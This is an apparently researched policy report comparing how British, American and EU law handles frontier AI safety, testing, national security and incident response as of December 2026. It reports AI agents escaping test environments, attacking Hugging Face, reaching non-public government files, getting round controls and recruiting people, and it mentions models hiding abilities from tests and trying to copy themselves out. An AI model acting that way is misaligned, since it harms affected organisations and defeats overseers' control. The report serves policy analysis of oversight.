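- **Cyber security.** It protects both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it, such as data centres.

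These obligations are legally binding but very general. Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is too much or who should carry out the tests. A developer that read only the Act would know it had to reduce the risk of a biological attack, but would have to guess when it had done enough.

### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details in its chapter on safety and security. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

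A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces the risks of its models, including those still in development. In the framework, the company sets points during development at which it will run quick tests, and names who is responsible for each part of the work. It also forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. It reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that it is inadequate.

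The company next identifies the risks that each model poses. It always has to examine four:

1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
2. loss of control
3. large-scale cyber-attacks
4. harmful manipulation, for example of large populations or important decision-makers

The company also considers other dangers, such as those to privacy, public mental health and democratic processes, and adds any that count as systemic to the risks it assesses. For each risk, it describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also reduce the chance that the model hides an ability because it has detected the test.

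The company then compares the results with its risk tiers, the measurable levels of danger defined in its framework. A company might set one tier at a model that helps a trained biologist recreate a known pathogen, and a higher one at a model that helps an amateur do so. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the framework describes the safeguards required at each tier. The company leaves a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

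If the risk is unacceptable by these criteria, the company must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. This is the strictest commitment in the chapter. Its weakness is that the company writes the criteria itself, which only have to be "appropriate" and justified. Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions and both follow the Code.

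Independent evaluators are meant to correct for this by testing the model before release, alongside the company's own staff. The evaluators can't depend on the company financially, and they get suitable access, which may include a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most tests, which is more definite than anything AISI can insist on.

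A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, so companies may use this second exception often. The Code doesn't require evaluators to be European, so AISI might be able to do some of the testing, and its voluntary tests in London could then help American developers comply with EU law.

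In a model report, the company explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The company also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why there were none. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report every six months.

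The AI Office usually receives the safety report by the day the model goes on sale, but does not have to approve it before release. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The public may therefore have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office can read the full report.

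The commitments continue after release. The company gives outside researchers free access to the model and can't take legal action against them for publishing what they find if they follow certain rules. It reports serious incidents to the AI Office within days. It also protects the model's parameters against theft, including by its own staff and by AI models. The chapter counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of a company's systems as an "insider threat" and calls for isolated environments to contain it. The chapter was written a year before agents from several companies broke out of such environments.

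### Who signed, and what refusing means

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. They accepted the chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Euronews (2025) had reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It rejected the rest, accusing the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also noted that the first list included no Chinese companies. The list of September 2026 doesn't include DeepSeek or Alibaba either. Meta refused to sign any of it. The company argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

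Refusing to sign the Code doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. Article 55 applies to every developer of a model with systemic risk, and a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains that non-signatories lose the legal certainty that the Code offers. Meta therefore can't be sure in advance that the Commission will accept its methods.

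Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid penalties, because the Code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Breaking the Code probably isn't conclusive evidence of a violation either, since the Commission enforces the Act rather than the Code. If a signatory abandoned its own framework, the Commission would have to show that doing so breached Article 55. The broken commitment would be useful evidence, but California's attorney general has an easier task, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework.

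### The timetable and the Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models began a year before the Commission could enforce them. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes that year as a grace period for developers to work with the AI Office.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
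| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban begins on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk AI systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

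The Omnibus is the package of amendments that grew out of the Commission's November 2025 simplification proposal. It postponed the high-risk rules to the last two dates in the table (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The Omnibus seems to have left the duties of frontier developers unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and it marks none in Articles 51, 52 or 53. The AI Office has also questioned developers about Article 55 since the Omnibus took effect. The Omnibus is therefore not evidence that the EU has retreated on frontier AI, though it did delay other protections.

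One change may even increase the AI Office's influence. It now supervises AI products as well as models when the same company makes both, which covers many of the best-known chatbots. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people when investigating such a product. These powers apply to investigations of products, not of the underlying models, but a developer's offices house the staff and records for both.

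### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right because Mätzler, who wrote *Takeaways*, is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, so he is closer to the companies that received the requests.

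The AI Office sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked developers about safety and security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor their models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

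Each document was titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer such a request about an AI product, but the rules for general-purpose models are stricter. Mondaq reports that a developer can be fined for ignoring a request, or for answering it inaccurately or incompletely. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and require the developer to correct any problems.

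On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also mentioned the Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

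The AI Office also takes reports and complaints from outsiders, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. Anyone can use the general complaints tool, but it excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a member of the public who suspects that a frontier developer has skipped its safety tests can't use it to complain.

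By early December 2026 no fine, formal model evaluation or recall under the rules for general-purpose models appears to have become public, which is not surprising after four months. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance would hurt a company more than a fine. The AI Office has so far shown that it is willing to ask difficult questions, but not how it will respond to unsatisfactory answers.

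### Burnham's four guardrails in EU law

Unlike Britain's guardrails, the EU's rules on frontier AI are legally binding, but the two have much in common. The Prime Minister's Office published four guardrails: control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. EU law already covered most of the first three when Burnham announced them.

| Guardrail | Binding on developers under the Act | Added by the Code for signatories | Missing |
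|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Examine loss of control for every model; go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | A fixed standard of human control |
| Transparency | Give documents to the AI Office on request; report serious incidents; publish a summary of training content | Send the AI Office a safety report on each model | A general duty to publish safety findings |
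| Independent verification | Cooperate when the Commission evaluates a model | Use outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Outside tests of every model; experts working inside laboratories |
| AI for good | Reduce systemic risks from misuse | Choose suitable safeguards, such as limiting early access to vetted users | A duty to build AI for science or medicine |

Transparency to governments is the closest match, but the EU requires less disclosure to the public. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. California's publication duty has no such condition. The public may therefore learn more under California's law, although EU officials can learn more than Californian officials.

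Control is harder to match to a requirement in the Act. The Act does require that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and intervene, which is close to what Burnham described, but the Omnibus delayed that requirement until December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models only have to manage the risk of losing control. This may be as much as a law can reasonably require now, given the AISI directors' doubts about existing techniques.

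The EU also has less control over how developers use models inside their own companies. The Act regulates models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 also says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

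Article 55 provides a counter-argument, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. The Code's signatories also agree to manage risk from development onwards. The two positions are compatible if the developer eventually sells the model, because the early work is then part of developing a regulated product. But if a company keeps its best model for its own researchers, the duties may never apply. The European Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the Act, but its *General FAQ* states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Californian law is clearer, since its reporting duties expressly cover internal use.

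The gap matters for recursive self-improvement, which would happen inside a company. The Code addresses it more directly than any British document that binds a developer. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, and its definition of loss of control includes AI that creates or improves other AI by itself. In the model report, a company must describe how it uses the model to develop other models and outline its plans for improving the model over the next six months, including any use of AI to do so. The AI Office therefore gets regular written information about a trend that AISI can follow only as far as companies let it. But neither the Act nor the Code limits how much of its research a company may hand over to AI.

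The Act also does not give the Commission an express power to halt training. Its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall apply to models on the market. Signatories promise to stop development if the risk becomes unacceptable, but they judge that themselves. The Commission could argue that a developer must pause a training run to meet its duty to reduce risks from development. The wording of Article 55 gives that argument some support, but nobody has tested it, and a developer would probably challenge it in court. Byrne's committee wanted Britain to have a power to stop. The EU has such a power over sales, but it is doubtful whether it extends to training.

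### Are the rules too heavy, or too trusting?

Meta's complaint about innovation is the best-known objection to the Code, and some of the required work is clearly expensive. A signatory has to model risks, pay for long tests, keep documents for ten years and find outside evaluators. The drafters reply in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had to make difficult trade-offs within legal constraints and that the result is the best framework of its kind. The Commission says the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden.

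The European Commission's reply is convincing about the safety chapter. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk, and the Code lets the smaller ones write less detailed reports. The costs of complying with the chapter are modest for a company that can afford a frontier training run. The objection is stronger for the basic duties in Article 53. More than 30 companies have received requests about training content, which suggests that these duties apply to many more companies than the safety chapter does.

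A related worry is that the rules delay new models. Searching for evaluators can take 20 business days and testing another 20, or eight weeks if a company does one after the other, but it can search while it trains the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, but Article 55 doesn't require developers to wait for that evaluation. The EU has no licensing system for frontier models. A cautious company may still release a model later in Europe because it isn't sure how the Commission will judge its safeguards, though that uncertainty should shrink as the AI Office handles more cases.

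The opposite criticism, that the EU trusts developers too much, is harder to answer. Developers choose the risk tiers, run many of the tests and report whether the result is acceptable. Outside evaluators only partly solve this problem, because the developer appoints them and decides what to do about their findings.

The Commission won't rely on developers' word alone. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. These steps are sensible, but the Commission was still working on the test environments in September 2026, a month after its powers took effect. By then AISI, which has no power to compel anyone, had been testing frontier models for almost three years. Until the Commission can run its own tests, it has to judge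 most models from documents that their developers wrote or paid for.

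## How does each weigh national security against public safety?

National security concerns threats to the state, while public safety concerns harm to people from any cause. AISI works closely with a national intelligence agency, whereas the European Commission has none of its own. This helps AISI test models for dangers to the state, but it also affects which dangers AISI looks for.

National security and public safety often overlap, as when a cyber-attack shuts down a hospital's computers. But some harms fall under only one of them, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose or a foreign spy copying a ministry's files. Officials protect the state partly by keeping secrets among a few allies, whereas people can avoid an unsafe product only if somebody tells them about it. A government's priorities show in which harms it counts, who decides what to do about them, what it keeps secret,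 and whether it treats security as a reason to restrict developers or to leave them alone.

### What changed when Britain renamed its institute

The AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 to explore every risk of AI, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) contrasts that remit with the one Peter Kyle announced on 14 February 2025, when he renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

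Kyle said the institute's scientists "are not politicians – nor should they be". Deciding what counts as discrimination, or which opinions a chatbot may express, involves political judgement. If the institute took sides on these questions, people might not trust its warnings about weapons. Kyle also gave the institute more security work. It would help the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, assess whether models could assist with science that has both civilian and military uses. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes committed using AI, such as making images of child sexual abuse.

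Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", which was partly true. Loss of control stayed in the remit even though it can happen without a hostile actor, and AISI's researchers kept publishing research on how chatbots sway people's political views. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, criticised the decision to drop bias from the remit. Regulators can still act when an employer or a lender discriminates with AI, but unlike AISI, they don't see frontier models before release. A bias from training could therefore spread into many products before any regulator noticed.

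AI can harm people in Britain without the involvement of a hacker or a hostile state. In December 2024, the Guardian reported on an assessment by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, of its own machine-learning program for detecting benefit fraud. The program picked out people of some ages and nationalities for investigation more often than others. AISI would probably not have examined it under either name, because it was not a frontier model.

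Some critics thought that ministers had Washington in mind. In the week of the renaming, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI, which about 60 countries had approved. Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’* describes a belief that siding with Trump on AI might protect Britain in his trade disputes. Herman Narula, who runs the British technology company Improbable, doubted that the Americans wanted much from Britain except access to its market. The government denied that it had refused to sign to align itself with the US. Its motives remain uncertain, but Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name almost four months before the Trump administration did the same.

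### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) suffered a cyber-attack on 26 November 2026 and took its online services down as a precaution. They were still down on 1 December (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Payments continued, and LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that the department put 600 extra staff on its telephone lines.

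Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the attack pointed to the use of AI tools, then said the government was confirming it. Downing Street's written statement said only that the evidence "suggested" this. The cautious wording is better supported, because attackers automated their work long before they had AI models. Officials had not named the attackers or the tools, or said whether people or an AI agent carried out the attack. The DWP had found no evidence of lost customer data, but its investigation was still open.

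The government treated the attack as a matter of both national security and public safety. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, joined the investigation, and Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. IBTimes UK reports that the DWP also promised not to sanction claimants who missed appointments because of the attack.

The Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget had provided £500 million on top of the £200 million from the last spending review. The new money is for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Without separate figures for each use, it is also unclear from the total whether the government puts the state or the public first.

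In cyber security, the same measures often serve both national security and public safety. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* summarises the centre's findings for the year to November 2026, when it received 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, weak passwords or deceiving staff. A pilot called Project DROMOS used frontier AI to find hundreds of possible flaws in the government's own code. Fixing them protects both state secrets and pensioners' records, and the only thing it requires from AI developers is access to their models.

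### Ministers' power to give directions

As introduced, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the Secretary of State direct an organisation it regulates, or that organisation's regulator, to take particular steps against a threat to national security. The government's examples were closer monitoring and the isolation of high-risk systems. The steps would have to be necessary and proportionate. An organisation that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

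This power is much stronger than the bill's clause on AI incidents, but it mainly applies to the organisations that need protection. A minister could tell an electricity company to disconnect an AI agent, or a British data centre to isolate the machines that run it. The minister could not direct the agent's developer unless the bill also covered the developer, for example as a critical supplier. The power would not have helped the DWP either, because the bill left out government services. After the attack, ministers promised an amendment, but it would commit them only to reviewing whether the rules should cover such services.

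The power also requires a threat to national security. If a popular AI companion encouraged British teenagers to harm themselves, it would be a serious danger to the public, but ministers would struggle to describe it as a threat to the state and would have to rely on other laws. They would be more likely to be able to use the power against an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, since British statutes generally leave "national security" undefined and judges usually defer to ministers about what it requires.

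Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking a large stake in a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers can block the deal on security grounds, but they have no equivalent power to stop an AI laboratory from releasing a model.

### American security policy restricts developers and frees them

President Trump's administration has used security to argue both for restricting AI companies and for leaving them alone. His executive order of 2 June 2026 contains both arguments. It opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then establishes the classified tests and voluntary reviews of frontier models.

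Export controls on chips are an older example. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Washington hopes this will slow the Chinese military's development of AI. The controls restrict chipmakers and help American AI developers by holding back their rivals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to much of the world and to the parameters of some advanced models. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

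That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But the payment doesn't make the chips less useful to the Chinese military, so commercial interests evidently influenced the decision too.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled Mythos 5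 and Fable 5 for everybody. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

The letter reportedly followed warnings that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, in The Indian Express, reports Anthropic's reply that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish its letter or evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right. Just Security argues that private directives like this leave the public uninformed about the threat.

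The legal basis was also doubtful. Between 2009 and 2014 the department had advised in three opinions that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive cancelled.

Even so, officials with no AI safety statute had taken two frontier models away from the public in a single day. Neither AISI nor the AI Office had done anything comparable by early December. But the directive was a strange way to protect people, because it restricted access by nationality. An American criminal could have kept using the models if Anthropic had been able to tell citizens from foreigners. A rule written for public safety would have been based on what the models could do in anyone's hands.

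Anthropic had already had a very different dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in early 2026. The label, which could limit federal agencies' use of Anthropic's models, came after the company insisted on safeguards against using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. That is a serious argument, and Burnham makes a similar one when he says that elected governments must shape AI. But within a few months the administration had cited security to penalise Anthropic twice, first for insisting on safeguards and then because someone had reportedly bypassed them.

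Security also determines much of what American officials test. CAISI examines American models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and also examines foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The result is useful safety information for anyone choosing a model, but it also helps the administration promote American products over Chinese ones.

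In October 2026 Trump's Super Intelligence Force told companies that reporting AI security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that the announcement specified no sanctions. Unlike the duty Haigh had spoken of, which fell on the government or the country, this one fell on the companies. The administration had resisted safety rules for almost two years, but it could apparently accept an obligation once it had a security reason for it.

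Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, also wanted the companies not to slow down. In Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors and said America had to stay ahead of them. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he described a government that knows about each step the companies take but is "not holding people back". This policy is coherent if incident reports are enough to keep the public safe. If they are not, the administration would have to decide whether to slow an American company down. It did so in June, but only by treating the danger as one from foreigners.

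### Washington's restriction on British testing

In September 2026, American security policy limited what Britain could test. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI before the US government had examined them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a report by Politico. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and claimed that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

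Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model and said that only a set of American organisations could use it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged this in a letter to MPs but said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

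The American request is defensible because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and every extra organisation that holds the model is another place it could be stolen from. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so Britain also needed time to repair its systems. The request treated one of America's closest intelligence partners as a security risk, or at least as a lower priority.

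The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The best first-hand account is a speech the next day by the minister Kanishka Narayan, who said that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Narayan did not say that Britain had lost any access. LBC reports that AISI was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini.

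Narayan would not promise that this would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was right to be cautious, because the arrangement is an understanding between officials that either side could drop. A British law giving AISI a right of access would only partly solve the problem. Under a directive like the one in June, AISI's British testers would count as foreign persons, and an American company could not comply with British law without breaking American law, so ministers would still need the US government's agreement to protect people in Britain.

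### Why the EU leaves national security to its members

The EU has much less scope to put national security ahead of public safety, because its member states kept most of the responsibility for national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union states that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act therefore leaves national governments' security powers untouched. It also exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act.

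The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Software that only an army uses to choose targets is outside the Act, but it would be covered if the police later used it to watch a football crowd, because the exclusion doesn't extend to law enforcement. The provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market should also keep its ordinary duties when a defence ministry is one of its customers.

Governments also cannot avoid EU law simply by invoking national security. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still covered national rules that made telecoms companies keep customers' data for the security services, because those rules imposed duties on private companies. When an intelligence agency builds and runs a surveillance system itself, people must rely instead on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, which is one reason civil liberties groups opposed the exclusion.

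The EU treats weapons and cyber-attacks as product risks of frontier models. A developer must assess whether its model could help anyone make a chemical weapon, whether a terrorist, a foreign agent or a reckless student. The Commission can act without first identifying an enemy. This comes closer to putting public safety first than the British or American approach does.

The disadvantage is that the AI Office has little access to intelligence, including the classified knowledge that weapons tests require. The EU has an Intelligence and Situation Centre, but it depends heavily on what national agencies choose to send. The treaties also let a member state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. AISI can ask GCHQ or defence scientists for help, while the AI Office has to ask national governments. Some of those governments are building their own testing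 bodies. France created one in January 2025, and the Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat helps to run it.

### Is "national security and society" a middle position?

The table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that count most | Cyber-attack, weapons, loss of control | Cyber-attack, weapons, losing the lead to China | Harm to health, safety and rights, including from weapons and loss of control |
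| Who decides | Ministers, with advice from AISI and the NCSC | The president and a few senior officials | The Commission for models; member states for national security |
| What is secret | Some of AISI's test results | The cyber tests, the review framework and the June directive | Developers' trade secrets and most of their safety reports |
| Effect of security on developers | Few direct restrictions | Occasional severe restrictions; also a reason not to regulate | Little at EU level, where product law sets the duties |

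Haigh's "society" was broader than public safety. LBC's preview of her speech had linked "public safety and national security", but when asked in Brighton about the role of trade unions, she also said the benefits of AI should reach workers, "not just shareholders or tech bros", LBC reported. If she meant "society" in that sense, the government owes people protection from unfair employers and lost jobs as well as from hackers.

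British policy on frontier AI gives national security more weight than public safety. The AI Security Institute (AISI) works with the intelligence agency and the defence laboratory, and it stopped working on bias when it began working on crime. The government can use its powers to give directions and block takeovers only when there is a threat to national security. British law also protects society through the consumer, equality and data protection regulators, but they mostly deal with AI after it is in use.

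The best evidence for a middle position is AISI's treatment of loss of control, a risk that can arise without a hostile actor. AISI studies it, advises the Prime Minister about it and kept it in its remit when it dropped bias. The distinction between security and safety makes little practical difference for that risk. The budget also gives Haigh's pairing some support, since part of the new money is for schools, hospitals and councils.

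Overall, though, Britain leans towards security. It considers much the same harms as American officials do, but is more concerned about loss of control. Unlike the United States, it has not used security as a general argument against regulation, and its duties to the public rarely apply to frontier model developers, unlike those in the EU. Ministers could bring the law closer to Haigh's words by allowing directions to prevent serious harm to the public as well as threats to national security. Burnham did not propose this on 30 November, even though the attack he was describing had just cut pensioners and benefit claimants off from online services.

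## What could each government do after the same AI incident?

Several of the AI incidents of summer 2026 became known because the organisations running the agents reported them. The law where the damage happens largely determines what else a government can find out and whether it can stop anything.

### The incidents of summer 2026

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber security test attacked Hugging Face. Mondaq puts the number involved at 700. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI recounts in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. During those four days, officials in any country could have read about the break-in, but even OpenAI did not know that its test had caused it.

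In June, an OpenAI agent had also reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. That case was public by 12 October, when Narayan, the AI minister, cited it as a warning for Britain.

Governments mostly responded by asking questions. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Australia held a hearing on the portal breach. Legislators can publicly embarrass a company, and a congressional committee can demand documents, but neither can order a developer to change or withdraw a model. The European Commission mentioned its power to recall models but had not used it by early December.

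Narayan (2026) gave the British government's view in a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*. He said that agents had got round technical controls, coordinated with one another in their hundreds and tried to get real people to act for them. The incidents all began in test or development environments, some of them badly configured, and some agents had been working on tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. He thought that existing security practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

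Narayan was describing failures by the organisations that ran the tests, and he said every organisation the agents affected had met its own country's cyber security standards. But most of the measures in his statement, such as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and guidance for businesses that use agents, were about defending possible victims. He also mentioned £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. He announced no new duty for developers. If the victims already met the standards, raising those standards deals with only part of the problem.

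One of the incidents was AISI's own. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. When it detected the incident, it stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. Ministers want companies to do the same, but companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet that AISI did not have. The incident also shows that expert testers can lose control of an agent.

### An invented case

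Suppose an American developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion is testing an AI agent. The agent runs on a frontier model that the company already sells in Europe and the United States. The company has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The agent leaves its test environment and disrupts a hospital's network. For three days staff work on paper and postpone operations, but no patient is harmed.

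The hospital could be in Manchester, Lyon or Sacramento. This section applies the law as of early December 2026, under which the absence of injuries matters a great deal.

### Manchester

Under regulations in force since 2018, a British hospital has up to 72 hours to tell its regulator about a cyber incident that seriously disrupts its services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was not yet law, would require organisations to report serious attacks on essential services within 24 hours, according to ITPro. This first notice would go to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and a fuller report would follow within 72 hours.

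These deadlines apply to the victim and its IT suppliers. In a February 2026 debate, the Conservative MP Lincoln Jopp asked whether a hospital would have to report an incident at its IT contractor or could leave that to the contractor (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)*, 2026). Both might have to report, because the bill gives each organisation its own duty, but it gives no such duty to the developer whose agent attacked them.

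A regulator could not easily fill this gap by designating the developer as a critical supplier, because breaking into the hospital's systems doesn't make the developer its supplier. If the hospital also bought the developer's chatbot, designation would be conceivable but slow. Under the bill as introduced, the regulator must consider whether the hospital could get the service elsewhere and whether the hospital's security duties would be enough to manage the risk. It must also consult other regulators, give the developer its reasons in writing and allow time for a reply. The hospital would be back online long before that process ended. Designation would also cover only the systems the developer uses to supply the hospital, which probably don't include a test environment.

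The bill's AI clause gives the government a better way to get information from the developer after a loss of control over an agent. But the details depend on later regulations, and a company in California might not cooperate. British officials might learn more from their American counterparts. Telecompaper reports that the government's amendments would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States.

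No British minister could order the developer to withdraw the model on the grounds that it was dangerous. Ministers could ask the developer to withdraw it, and Burnham has shown he can get the companies' attention. The Prime Minister's Office says he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he gave evidence to MPs, and planned to call the head of OpenAI. A phone call may well be the fastest way to stop a runaway agent, but it works only if the developer agrees.

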